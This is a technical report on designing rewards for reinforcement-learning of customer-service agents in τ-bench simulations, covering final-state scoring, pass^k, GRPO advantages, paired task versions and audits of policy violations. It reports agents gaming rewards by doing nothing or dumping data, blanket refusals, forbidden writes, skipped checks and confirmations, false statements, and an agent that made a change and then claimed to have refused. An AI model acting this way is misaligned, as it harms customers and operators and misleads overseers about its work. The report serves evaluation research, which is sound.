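# Reward design for operator-policy compliance in simulated customer-service training

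## What does the agent do in these simulations, and what does a reward measure?

Customer-service agents built on large language models look up accounts and make changes for customers, such as rebooking flights, issuing refunds and canceling orders. A business that deploys such an agent gives it an operator policy, the written rules for which changes the agent may make and under what conditions. Customers regularly ask for things the policy forbids, and a compliant agent must refuse.

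Developers can train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and a numerical reward determines which attempts become more likely. Practicing on real customers would be slow and mistakes would cost money, so the agent practices in a simulation, with a mock database and a second language model playing the customer. If only granted requests earn a reward, the agent learns to grant them whether or not the policy allows it. It learns to refuse if refusals are rewarded too easily.

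### A cancellation that the policy forbids

For example, a customer might ask an airline's agent to cancel and refund an economy ticket that they booked four days ago without travel insurance. The flight is running as planned, but the customer's plans have changed.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives its simulated agent an airline policy that permits a cancellation if any one of four conditions holds: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason for cancelling. None of these holds here, so the agent should look up the reservation, confirm this, and tell the customer no. *EDGEGEN* (2026), a method for generating unusual test cases for tool-calling agents, requires the agent in the same situation to deny the cancellation and explain the specific reasons,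 without cancelling anyway or escalating the case unnecessarily. An agent that does this and leaves the reservation unchanged has made a correct denial. If the same customer had a business-class ticket, the same answer would be a wrongful denial, because the policy allows that cancellation.

The agent receives the policy as text in its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the conversation. At each turn it either writes to the customer or makes one tool call. A read call looks up data, such as a reservation's details, while a write call changes the database. In τ²-bench, the airline agent has six read tools and six write tools for a mock database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations.

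The software does not stop the agent from cancelling the four-day-old ticket. The policy states that the cancellation tool does not check eligibility and that the agent must make sure the rules apply before calling it. If the agent calls the tool anyway, the reservation is cancelled. This is a forbidden write, meaning a write call that the operator policy does not allow in that situation. The software does enforce some other rules. systems-analysis.ru's *Τ-bench*, an encyclopedia-style overview, gives the example of a tool that rejects a payment method belonging to someone else.

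The user simulator is a language model that plays the customer from a hidden script. Scripts in τ²-bench state the reason for the call, what the customer knows and does not know, and how to react to particular answers. A script for the cancellation example might contain a name, a user id, the change of plan, and an instruction to ask twice more before accepting a refusal. Under general guidelines, the simulator should reveal information only as the agent asks for it, invent nothing, and end the conversation with a stop marker once it has met its goal. The agent never sees the script. The simulator sees the agent's messages but not its database calls, so the agent has to include in its messages whatever it wants the customer to know.

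Scripts often include fallbacks. One retail customer in τ²-bench wants to remove an air purifier from an order. If the agent cannot do that, the customer wants to cancel the whole order, but only for a refund to a gift card, and otherwise wants to keep everything. The task's author includes these details so that the script, the policy and the starting database together leave one permissible outcome, which a program can check for. The author lists the write calls that a correct agent would make, and the database after those calls is the gold final state. For the forbidden cancellation, the list is empty, so the gold final state is the starting database.

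### The τ-bench family

These simulations come from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced the first version, *τ-bench*, in June 2024 with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in April 2025. The name τ-bench stands for tool, agent and user.

τ²-bench followed in June 2025. Its main addition is a telecom domain in which the customer has tools too, and can for instance switch off airplane mode on a mock phone when the agent asks. Barres and colleagues composed 2,285 telecom tasks by program and kept a balanced sample of 114. They also revised the airline and retail policies and tasks, and the cancellation rules above come from that revision.

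The corrected release came out on March 18, 2026. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement describes a broad set of fixes to the airline, retail and telecom tasks, including repairs to answer keys that listed the wrong actions. Many of the fixes came from an audit at Amazon, and several came from Anthropic. The release also added voice conversations and a banking domain, where the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents. Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026), a packaged version from April, contains 375 tasks over the four text domains.

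Results from different versions are not directly comparable. In the 2024 experiments, the best agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, passed about 61 percent of retail attempts and 35 percent of airline attempts. Sierra reports that by 2026, frontier models routinely pass 80 percent on airline, retail and telecom. Better models account for much of that improvement, but the tasks also changed. Training studies sometimes use two versions deliberately. For example, *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) trains an agent on the first version's tasks and evaluates it on the second's.

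### The reward formula and pass^k

The original reward is a product of two checks, each of which yields 0 or 1:

r = r_action × r_output

The first factor, r_action, is 1 if the database at the end of the conversation matches the gold final state. The second, r_output, is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the task requires, such as a refund total the customer asked for. The formula multiplies the two, so a failure on either check makes the reward 0. This is a final-state reward. It does not depend on how many read calls the agent made, the order in which it worked, or how it phrased its messages.

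In the cancellation example r_action is 1 if the reservation is still there, untouched, along with everything else in the database. If the task's author specified no required information, r_output is 1 automatically. (An agent that did nothing at all would therefore score 1 too, a difficulty that the next section takes up.)

Under such a formula, the outcome depends mostly on write calls. *SABER* (2025) fitted a regression to τ-bench transcripts from three models and found that each additional deviation in the write calls cut the odds of success by 55 to 92 percent on airline tasks and by 87 to 96 percent on retail tasks. The scoring partly explains this, because success depends on the final database and only write calls can change it.

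τ²-bench kept both checks and added three more. A status assertion tests a specific condition in the simulated world, for example whether the customer's phone has service. A natural-language assertion tests a written statement about the conversation, for example that the agent diagnosed the cause of the problem. Action matching tests whether the expected tool calls occur in the transcript. Each task uses some subset of the five.

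Papers differ somewhat on which subset applies to airline and retail tasks. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) defines a pass as the database check plus the communicated-information check, while *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) lists the database state and the natural-language assertions. The difference matters for training because a program can compare two databases with little compute, while checking a natural-language assertion usually requires another language model.

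Benchmark scores are the average reward over tasks and attempts. A business also cares whether the agent gets the same case right every time, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k independent attempts at a task. If c of n attempts at a task succeed, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. The benchmark's pass^k score is the average of these estimates over tasks. For a task with three successes in four attempts, pass^1 is 0.75, pass^2 is 3/6 = 0.5, and pass^4 is 0.

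Two agents with the same pass^1 can differ widely on this measure. An agent that always passes half of the tasks and always fails the other half scores 0.5 at every k, while one that passes each task half of the time scores 0.5 at k = 1 but about 0.06 at k = 4. Real agents fall between these extremes. Kang and colleagues measured OpenAI's GPT 5.4 on the 50 airline tasks at 0.64 for pass^1 and 0.46 for pass^4. In 24 of those tasks, by their classification, the agent must prevent a forbidden change, as in the running example. Such cases are therefore not unusual in the airline domain, but they make up only 7 of the 114 retail tasks the study used. On the 24 airline tasks, the model scored 0.865 for pass^1 and 0.75 for pass^4, so even where it should have held back, it failed at least one of four attempts on a quarter of the tasks.

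### How a reward changes the agent

Training uses these scores to change the model. A rollout is one complete simulated conversation that the agent produces during training. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), runs several rollouts of the same task, scores each, and compares the scores. "Policy" in that name is the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained, not the airline's rules. The user simulator usually stays fixed during training, as in *MIMESIS* (2026). There, the customer's words and the tools' outputs stay in the agent's context, but the agent is not trained to produce them.

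The comparison yields a group-relative advantage for each rollout:

advantage of rollout i = (reward of rollout i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes the text of that rollout more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. The formula usually includes a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the model.

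Suppose the agent attempts the forbidden cancellation four times, and the task requires no particular information:

| Rollout | What the agent does | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the reservation, denies the request, holds to it | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Looks up the reservation, denies, then cancels when the customer pleads | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Cancels as soon as it has the reservation number | 0 | −0.58 |
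| 4 | Looks up the reservation, misreads the booking date, cancels | 0 | −0.58 |

The last column is calculated from the mean reward, 0.25, and the standard deviation, 0.43. The update pushes the agent towards the conduct in rollout 1 and away from the conduct in the others. When the reward depends only on the outcome, all the text the agent wrote in a rollout receives the same advantage, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks* (2026) explains. In rollout 2, the agent makes a proper lookup and a proper denial before it gives in, and the update discourages both along with the cancellation. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) gives another example of this problem, in which a turn that asks for a missing date receives the same credit as a turn that repeats a failed search.

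Now suppose all four rollouts end in a correct denial. Each reward is 1 and the mean is 1, so each advantage is 0 and the reward contributes nothing to the update. This does little harm, since the agent already behaves well. If all four rollouts end in a forbidden cancellation, each reward is 0 and the mean is 0, so each advantage is again 0 and the agent receives no correction, even though it broke the rule every time. *ECHO* (2026), a study of agents that work in a computer terminal, makes this point about groups in which every attempt fails.

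Trainers often select tasks with this in mind. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) trains agents to operate desktop software, using only the 74 of 172 tasks that the starting model passed between 10 and 90 percent of the time, at eight rollouts per task. The same consideration applies to rare violations. If an agent makes a forbidden write in 2 percent of its attempts at a task and otherwise succeeds, about 85 percent of its groups of eight will contain no violation and so provide no training signal. In a group with one violation and seven successes, the violating attempt receives a large negative advantage of −2.65.

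### Four kinds of policy clause

A reward can create such differences between rollouts only if it measures the conduct in question. The clauses of an operator policy differ in whether a reward measures the conduct they govern, and can be sorted into four kinds. The examples come from the τ²-bench airline policy.

| Kind of clause | Example | Can a final-state reward observe a breach? |
|---|---|---|
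| Prohibition | The agent may not change the number of passengers on a reservation | Yes, if the breach leaves the database different from the gold final state |
| Precondition on facts | The agent may cancel only if one of the four conditions holds | Yes, as to the result; no, as to whether the agent checked |
| Required procedure | The agent must list the details of a change and obtain an explicit yes before making it | No |
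| Rule on what the agent says | The agent may not offer compensation that the customer has not asked for | Only where the task lists information that the agent must give |

Comparing databases works well for prohibitions and preconditions, because both concern which changes reach the database. For a precondition, the task's author has already looked up the booking date, the cabin and the insurance, applied the rule, and recorded the result as the gold final state. Computing the reward doesn't involve applying the rule again, so an agent that denies the cancellation on a guess, without opening the reservation, gets the same reward as one that denies it after checking all four conditions.

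The database does not record whether the agent followed procedure. For example, if a customer is entitled to cancel and the agent cancels without first asking for confirmation, the database ends up the same as if the customer had confirmed, and the reward is 1 in both cases. Action matching, where a task uses it, can detect a missing tool call, but it can't detect a missing confirmation because the customer's confirmation is not a tool call.

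The required-information check can detect that the agent left a listed fact out of its messages, but not that it added a false reason, a personal recommendation or an unprompted offer, unless the customer acts on the addition and the database changes as a result.

The two kinds of requirement that a final-state reward measures poorly make up a substantial share of the policies. Kang and colleagues classify 67.4 percent of the airline policy, 98 percent of the telecom policy and nearly all of the retail policy as procedural requirements. Their category is broader than the one in the table because it includes eligibility checks, which this report classes partly as preconditions. Requirements that steps follow a fixed order account for 54 percent in telecom, but only 4.7 percent in airline and 3.6 percent in retail. Most of the airline and retail procedure therefore consists of steps that must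 be completed before the agent makes a write call, but can be done in any order.

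## How does a correct denial earn reward when nothing in the database changes?

Under a final-state reward, a denial earns a reward of 1 because the agent left the database unchanged. A careful denial of the forbidden cancellation therefore earns the same reward as a guessed denial or no reply at all.

### Four possible outcomes

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) sorts each conversation into one of four outcomes based only on whether the task calls for a write and whether the agent made one.

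| | The agent makes a write call | The agent makes no write call |
|---|---|---|
| **The task calls for a write** | Completed request, provided the write is the right one | Missed action, such as a wrongful denial |
| **The task calls for no write** | Forbidden write | Correct denial, or no answer at all |

A final-state reward gives 1 for a correctly completed request and for anything in the bottom right cell, and 0 otherwise. Forbidden writes are common where the policy has many preconditions. Without a safeguard, Im's agents made a forbidden write in 58 of 300 airline conversations, but in only 2 of 240 retail conversations. Im suggests the retail figure is low because few retail tasks require a refusal.

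Knowing whether the task called for a write and whether the agent made one is not enough to judge a completed request. Im and a colleague labeled 120 conversations by hand and found that the agent's decision about writing to the database was wrong in 53. A check based on those two facts caught 24 of the 53. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the task called for a write and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. Comparing whole databases can catch wrong content, but it adds nothing in the bottom right cell.

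### What an idle agent scores

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, measured the problem on the original τ-bench with two agents that made no attempt at the job. The first immediately returned an empty response. It passed 38 percent of airline tasks, compared with 35 percent for the GPT-4o agent, and 6 percent of retail tasks. The second printed all the data and passed 40 percent and 9.6 percent. Its additional passes come from tasks that require a particular piece of text, sometimes as short as "4". The scorer checks only whether that text appears somewhere in the agent's messages, and a dump of the database contains it.

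Both agents do the same thing on every attempt, so their pass^k stays constant as k increases, while a real agent's falls. The idle agent's lead over a real agent therefore grows with k, even though pass^k is meant to identify unreliable agents.

Later revisions of the tasks did not fix this problem. An agent that does nothing would pass 48 percent of the τ²-bench airline tasks if none of the 24 that Kang and colleagues class as denials requires the agent to give the user particular information.

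When training uses these scores as rewards, a weak agent may get most of its reward from tasks that call for no action. In *WorkBench* (2024), a benchmark of office tasks, 122 of the 690 tasks are of this kind. The best agent scored 75 percent on them and 36 percent on the rest, while another agent scored 77 percent on them and 2 percent on the rest.

Trainers also have to decide how to score conversations that never end properly. The τ-bench scorer runs only after the simulated customer sends a stop marker or the agent calls a terminating tool, such as a transfer to a human. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examined an agent whose conversations often lacked such an ending. When the scorer was run on the actions the agent had taken, its score on 41 tasks rose from 30 to 43 percent, and most of the gain came from tasks that call for no write. Giving unfinished rollouts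 0 therefore penalizes some correct denials, while scoring them by the final state of the database rewards the agent for stalling. An agent that transfers every customer to a human also passes the denial tasks, because it leaves the database unchanged.

### Requiring the agent to state the deciding fact

The simplest fix is to give each denial task a required fact or reason under r_output, so that an empty reply scores 0. The author has to write a line or two per task.

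In the cancellation example, the reason for a denial is always that none of the four conditions holds, so an agent can give this reason to every customer without opening a reservation. If the customer's script leaves out the exact booking date, that date is a better fact to require because the agent has to find it in the record.

Text-matching checks are also easy to game. Zhu and colleagues recommend that such a check handle negation, withstand an agent that lists every possible answer, and look for something too complex to guess. A check for "24 hours", for example, passes both "you booked more than 24 hours ago" and its opposite. A judge, which is a language model that reads and scores the transcript, can tell the two statements apart, but it adds a model call to every rollout and makes its own errors.

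*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of check. When the agent should hold back from a change, it passes only if it made none of the critical write calls and a judge finds that its final reply explicitly refuses or asks for clarification. An agent fails if it stops without saying so, or if it makes the change and then claims to have refused, which the researchers observed in frontier models.

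τ²-bench has moved only part of the way. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), the March 2026 release scores 112 of its 114 retail tasks on the database plus statements for a judge to assess, but only 40 of those tasks contain any statements. Airline tasks, nearly half of them denials, still use the database and required-information checks.

### Requiring a lookup before the denial

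An agent can also reach the right decision by guessing, as Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentOrca*, a benchmark of 663 tasks in five domains, including banking and healthcare. For each action a customer can request, *AgentOrca* lists the conditions that must hold and the tools that can verify each one. A program turns these lists into a graph and compares it with the agent's tool calls. To pass, the agent must complete the required verifications in order, break no condition, and leave the database in the right state. Skipped or misordered verification was the most common kind of error across the models tested.

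The author has to write those lists, and for denials they are harder to get right than they look. An agent can grant a cancellation if any one of four conditions is true, so it must find all four false before it can deny one. Other rules require every condition to be true, so a single failed condition justifies a denial. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, an applicant for a driving test must be at least 16 and have passed a knowledge test. A checker that required both lookups would penalize an agent for sensibly stopping once it found one condition false.

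The rule also has to cover conversations in which the agent changes no data. *SENTINEL* (2026), which trains agents on retail tasks, subtracts 0.5 from the reward if the agent skips a required authentication step before a call that changes data. A denial contains no such call, so an agent that refuses a customer it never identified loses no reward.

An agent can easily satisfy even a well-written lookup requirement by opening the reservation, ignoring what it finds, and denying the request. A reward for reading the record therefore does not show that the record affected the decision. If each lookup earns its own reward, as in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, the agent may also make lookups it doesn't need.

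### Pairing an allowed and a forbidden version

To test that, a trainer can give the agent the same request under two different records. In one version of the cancellation the customer holds an economy ticket, in the other a business-class ticket, and everything else is identical. The policy forbids the first cancellation and allows the second. Assuming that the agent carries out any cancellation correctly, three simple strategies earn:

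| Strategy | Forbidden version | Allowed version | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always deny | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always grant | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Check eligibility, then decide | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that tosses a coin also averages 0.5. Liu and colleagues score their 263 pairs more strictly, counting a pair only if the agent gets both versions right. An agent that always acts or always refuses then scores 0, and one that chooses at random averages at most 25 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, at 59.5 percent. That figure depends partly on the judge, because in 132 of the pairs the customer wants a report rather than a change, so there is no write to check.

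GRPO compares rollouts only within a task, so rollouts from the two versions are never in the same group. Pairing works through the sum of the updates from both versions. Suppose the agent produces four rollouts on each version: two deny without checking, one grants without checking, and one checks first.

| Conduct | Advantage, forbidden version | Advantage, allowed version | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
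| Denies without looking (each of two) | +0.58 | −1.00 | −0.42 |
| Grants without looking | −1.73 | +1.00 | −0.73 |
| Checks, then decides | +0.58 | +1.00 | +1.58 |

If training includes only the version of the task where policy forbids the request, the update reinforces denials made without checking exactly as strongly as the denial made after checking. When training also includes the version where policy allows the request, checking is the only behavior that receives positive net reinforcement across the two.

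The two versions must look alike until the agent opens the record. If only the customers in forbidden versions mention a change of plan, the agent can learn to deny on that cue and skip the lookup. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) guards against this with 188 pairs of office tasks in a simulated company. In one pair, a supervisor asks the agent to approve a payment of 86,400. The standing limit is 100,000, but a notice lowers it to 50,000, and the versions differ in whether the notice has taken effect. Of the 155 pairs in which the agent has to look up the deciding fact, 115 use word-for-word identical requests. AgentAbstain tests for the lookup less directly, because in 166 of its pairs the agent can spot the difference in the instruction or the list of tools before it looks anything up.

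Pairs also reveal differences between models that don't show up in a compliance score. In Zhao and Lin's tests, GPT 6 Astra and Gemini 4 avoided the prohibited action at nearly the same rate in forbidden versions (99.1 and 98.2 percent), but GPT 6 Astra completed only 84.2 percent of the allowed versions, against 94.2 percent for Gemini 4. Across 12 models, 79.1 percent of paired runs succeeded in both versions.

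The main difficulty is building an allowed version that an agent can actually complete. When Zhao and Lin's reviewers examined 53 failed runs on allowed versions, they traced 35 to defects in the tasks, typically an approval or limit that the agent had no way to look up, and only 15 to excessive caution. Training on a pair with such a defect would reward denial on the version that calls for it and never penalize denial on the allowed version. After repairs, three models completed the affected tasks in 45 of 48 runs. In the other three runs, GPT 6.1 Sol wrongly denied the request because it had not read the record showing that the request was allowed.

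Programs can do much of the case writing. Li and colleagues switch each condition of a rule on or off, have a language model write a matching request and database, and run the case to confirm that it has the intended outcome. Each case cost $0.014 on average.

A pair of task versions still doesn't cover cases where the records don't settle whether the action is allowed. To test such cases, Zhao and Lin removed the deciding evidence from 27 tasks. Six models then took the restricted action in 10.3 percent of runs, compared with 3.5 percent when the records showed that they lacked permission. Four privacy tasks account for 61 of the 100 errors, so the effect may not be general. Even so, a third version of each task, in which the deciding fact is missing and the agent should hold off, would cover these cases.

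### How the task mix rewards passivity

Most training sets consist of unpaired tasks. If the reward checks only the database, an agent that never writes to it earns q on average, where q is the share of tasks that call for a denial. An agent that tries to grant every request, and carries out a proportion s of the permitted changes correctly, earns (1 − q) × s. The agent that never writes therefore earns more whenever s is below q / (1 − q).

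On the τ²-bench airline tasks, q is 0.48, so an agent that grants every request would have to get 92 percent of permitted changes right to match an idle agent. GPT 5.4 reached 43.3 percent in Kang and colleagues' tests. On the retail tasks, where 7 of 114 are denials, the threshold is under 7 percent and an idle agent earns almost no reward. Training only on retail tasks therefore gives an agent little incentive to refuse, while training only on airline tasks lets it do fairly well by refusing everyone.

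The mix of denial tasks and permitted changes can also decide which of two real agents scores higher. Kang and colleagues tested GPT 5.4 on airline tasks with and without ToolGuard, a program that blocks tool calls that break encoded rules. ToolGuard raised the pass rate on denial tasks from 86.5 to 96.9 percent but cut the rate on permitted changes from 43.3 to 21.2 percent. On the actual mix, the unguarded agent scores higher overall, at 64 percent versus 57.5 percent. If more than about 68 percent of the tasks were denials, the guarded agent would score higher, even with the same pass rates on each type of task.

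In GRPO, each task has its own mean reward, so the mix of tasks affects training through how many groups push toward or away from denial. The effect can be large and hard to predict. The clearest measurements come from a related problem, training search agents to decline questions they can't answer. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mixes with 10, 20 and 30 percent unanswerable questions. The trained agents refused 6, 29 and 52 percent of test questions, respectively. Accuracy was 47.2 percent with no unanswerable questions in the mix and 30.5 percent when they made up 30 percent of it. When the researchers first trained the model on worked examples from a stronger one, the same mixes produced refusal rates of only 0.1, 0.4 and 1.8 percent. This model probably refused so rarely that its groups seldom contained a refusal to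 reinforce.

They also tried giving a small fixed reward for refusing any question. Without the worked examples, a reward of 0.05 was enough to make the agent refuse 99.9 percent of the time. These agents had no policy to follow and no database to change, so the figures don't carry over to customer service. But a final-state reward gives an idle agent 1 on every denial task, twenty times as much, and the allowed tasks have to outweigh it. Each guarded tool needs its own allowed tasks, because an agent that sees the cancellation tool only in tasks where the policy forbids it has no reason to learn when to call it.

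### When every rollout denies

Once every rollout of a denial task earns 1, the task no longer provides a training signal. If five of eight rollouts read the reservation before denying the request and three guess, all eight earn the same reward, so training does not discourage the guessing.

Groups in which every rollout earns the same reward also change the mix of tasks that the agent effectively trains on. Suppose that half of the tasks are denials, and that the agent passes 95 percent of attempts at those and 50 percent of attempts at permitted changes. With eight rollouts per task, about a third of the denial groups contain any difference in reward, compared with 99 percent of the others. Denials then make up only a quarter of the groups that contribute to training, so most of the training signal comes from tasks where the agent should act. If this makes the agent too willing to act,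 it will make forbidden writes again and more denial groups will contribute to training, but only after the agent has got worse.

Trainers often deliberately discard uninformative groups. SENTINEL keeps batches with real reward differences and periodically generates new tasks from failed rollouts, meaning those that scored below 0.5. A lucky denial scores 1, however, so it never enters this pool of failures. If the reward also required a fact or lookup, rollouts that guessed would score lower, which would create reward differences within groups and add those rollouts to the failure pool.

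### Requests that are partly allowed

A customer might also combine requests, such as cancelling one reservation in business class and another in uninsured economy. In the gold final state, only the business-class reservation is cancelled, so an agent that does nothing fails, as does one that cancels both. A single task of this kind tests much of what a pair of separate tasks would. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark of safety in long tasks, lists narrowing a request to the permitted part as a separate response from blocking it. Zhao and Lin include 12 batch items, each with one problem case among 10 to 20 routine ones.

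In such tasks, an all-or-nothing score mostly measures whether the agent finished the permitted work. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, includes 165 tasks with at least one forbidden action or protected record. In 2,640 attempts at these tasks, agents respected every prohibition 91.2 percent of the time, and most failures came from the parts they were supposed to complete. The score is a coarse training signal because it gives 0 both to an agent that cancels both reservations and to one that correctly refuses the economy cancellation but makes a mistake on the other.

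Partial credit would separate them, but it brings back one of the shortcuts. If refusing the forbidden part earns 0.5 by itself, an agent that does nothing gets 0.5, and if completing the allowed part earns 0.5 by itself, so does an agent that grants everything. The all-or-nothing score gives both agents 0, but it also produces more groups in which every rollout scores 0.

The parts of a request can also depend on each other. Liu and colleagues describe a traveler who asks an agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Frontier models cancelled first, then found no suitable seat, and left the traveler with no reservation. A task's author therefore has to specify whether the customer wants the permitted part without the rest. Otherwise, one simulated customer may accept the permitted part and another may withdraw the whole request, and a single gold final state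 can't match both outcomes.

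## Which policy violations does a final-state check miss?

A final-state check misses policy violations that leave the database exactly as it should be, so the agent still receives a reward of 1. Violations that change the final database already lose the agent its reward.

### Violations that already cost the reward

Most forbidden writes, such as cancelling the four-day-old economy ticket, fail the task. Such errors are common on airline tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found that 78 percent of a low-cost agent's failures ended in a wrong database without any tool reporting an error. That figure may include permitted changes the agent made incorrectly. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) estimates that policy violations account for about a quarter of failed airline runs.

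Other rules concern the order of events, which the final database doesn't record. *LEANGUARD* (2026) replayed τ²-bench conversations against a set of encoded rules and found 33 rule-breaking calls that had changed data. Of these, 17 broke a rule about what has to happen first, 14 broke a rule about the state of the records, and three broke an outright prohibition (one call falls into two categories).

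### Violations that leave the database correct

Suppose the customer in the running example says they booked this morning. The agent believes them, applies the 24-hour rule and cancels without opening the reservation. The record shows a booking four days ago, so the cancellation is a forbidden write and the reward is 0.

Now suppose the customer did book this morning. The agent does the same thing, but the gold final state now includes the cancellation, so the reward is 1. Rabinovich and colleagues saw agents skip the date check on a nearly identical request, and call this a near-miss. They also describe a clinic assistant that gives discounts to Gold members, where nearly every agent skipped the membership lookup when a customer mentioned being one. If simulated customers usually tell the truth, training reinforces skipping these checks, and a real customer could then get a refund by giving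 a false date.

A missing confirmation usually leaves no trace in the database. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) found that writing to the database without the required confirmation was the agent's most common violation on both airline and retail tasks.

An agent can also make a forbidden write and then undo it. If it changes a delivery address without permission and then restores the old one, the final database can match the expected one, although a real order might have shipped in the meantime. Cancellations are harder to undo because if the agent cancels the economy ticket and books the same flights again, the database contains both a cancelled reservation and a new one, so the reward is still 0. The audits described below don't count reversals separately, but an audit that tests every write would catch the first change.

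Finally, the agent can say something the policy forbids. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes a customer who falsely claimed Gold membership and demanded compensation for a delay. The agent looked up the profile, which listed a regular membership, but transferred the customer to a human with a summary that called them a Gold member. The agent earned a reward of 1 because it had changed nothing in the database, but the human could have relied on the summary and paid Gold compensation. Another agent offered a $100 certificate to a customer who wasn't eligible for one. A third told a customer about a 48-hour free cancellation window that isn't in the policy. In the running example, an agent could refuse the cancellation and still make that false statement.

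### How often passing runs contain a violation

Rabinovich and colleagues ran six models four times on each of the 50 airline tasks. They used a policy checker, a program that tests tool calls against encoded rules, to work out which lookups each write required. They then searched the conversation before that write for those lookups or equivalent ones. Agents most often skipped checking a flight's status before moving a customer onto it.

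Yu and colleagues tested every write against hand-encoded policy clauses, 16 for airline and 11 for retail, including the confirmation requirement. They ran Google's Gemma 4 26B with and without a gate, a policy checker that runs before each tool call and can block it. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) applied the same 16 airline clauses to rollouts from a smaller agent in training.

| Study | What counts as a violation | Share |
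|---|---|---|
| Rabinovich and colleagues, airline | A write without a required lookup, in a run that ends correctly | 8 to 17 percent of runs with at least one write; 4 to 8.5 percent of all runs |
| Kang and colleagues, no guard | A write without a required lookup | 25.4 percent of writes in passing airline runs; 47.6 percent in retail |
| Yu and colleagues, no gate | A write that breaks an encoded clause | 17 of 98 passing airline runs; 52 of 239 in retail |
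| Yu and colleagues, with gate | The same | 0 of 119 passing airline runs; 11 of 229 in retail |
| Yu, no gate | The same | 10 of 189 passing airline runs |
| Yu, with gate | The same | 1 of 152 passing airline runs |
| Cao and colleagues | Any of six faults found by a judge, including false statements | 27 to 78 percent of passing runs, depending on the model and domain |

The 8 to 17 percent is a share of conversations, not of write calls. Each model made at least one write in 85 to 144 of its 200 runs, and the denominator includes all of those runs, even the failed ones. Near-misses can only occur in runs that ended correctly, so they would make up a larger share of the successful runs with a write. OpenAI's GPT5-chat had 17 near-misses in 98 runs with a write. By coincidence, Yu and colleagues' airline figure is also 17 of 98, but their 98 are passing runs, many of which may contain no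 write.

### Why the rates differ so much

Part of the spread comes from these denominators. Nearly half of the airline tasks call for a denial, and an agent that passes one of them has usually made no write that a checker could fault, so including these runs lowers the violation rate. Kang and colleagues leave them out and count individual writes, which helps explain why their airline figure is higher than Rabinovich and colleagues' figure for a similar kind of violation. Kang and colleagues' telecom figure was zero, but they warn that the telecom check was too easy to satisfy for this to show that agents followed procedure well.

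The near-miss rate also varies by model. In Rabinovich and colleagues' tests, the rate among runs with a write was 8.6 percent for GPT-oss-120b and 17.3 percent for GPT5-chat. A model that fails less often doesn't necessarily check more. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest failure rate of the six models tested, at 23 percent, but its near-miss rate was 14 percent.

Differences between agents probably also explain most of the gap between 17 of 98 and 10 of 189. Both figures come from ungated airline runs checked against the same 16 clauses. But the first agent was Gemma with no extra training, while the second was apparently Qwen3-8B after Yu had trained it on successful, violation-free runs. On held-out tasks, agents trained this way made about 0.75 writes per conversation, compared with 1.41 for Gemma across all 50 tasks, so they had fewer chances to break a rule. The simulated customer also ran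 on a different model, and the 189 successes came only from the training tasks.

A gate lowers the rate directly, because a blocked call never reaches the database. Passing runs can then contain only violations that the gate's rules don't cover. In Yu and colleagues' retail runs, for instance, the audit had a rule on where a refund may go, but the gate did not. Not every guard lowers the rate of missing lookups. Kang and colleagues also tested PolicyGuard, which has a language model check each write. With PolicyGuard, the retail rate was almost unchanged, at 47.3 percent, and the airline rate was higher, at 32.5 percent.

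A looser reading of one clause can roughly halve the number of violating runs. The airline and retail policies require the customer's confirmation before a write, but a customer might approve two changes with one "yes". Yu and colleagues' main analysis requires a separate confirmation for each write, which they consider closer to the policy's wording. If one confirmation may cover every change the agent announced, their rates of violation-free success imply that the violating runs fall from 17 to 9 of 98 on airline tasks and from 52 to 24 of 239 on retail tasks.

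Other readings of the policy are wrong or at least disputable. Yu and colleagues' rule against modifying basic economy tickets also flags cabin-only changes, which the policy permits. *Soteria* (2026) describes an agent that upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it under the rule for business-class tickets. *Soteria* classes this as a workaround that the policy doesn't allow, yet the run received full credit. Since the benchmark compares whole databases, the gold final state presumably includes the upgrade, which would mean the task's author considered it legitimate. The agent also cancelled without checking whether the customer had already flown part of the trip, an omission that left no trace in the database.

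Even with an agreed reading, the checker can misreport what happened. Rabinovich and colleagues hand-labeled about 400 runs by two agents and found near-misses in 7 percent of each agent's runs. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched the labels exactly. Code written by GPT5.1-Codex put the rates at 17 and 20 percent because it often failed to find lookups the agent had made.

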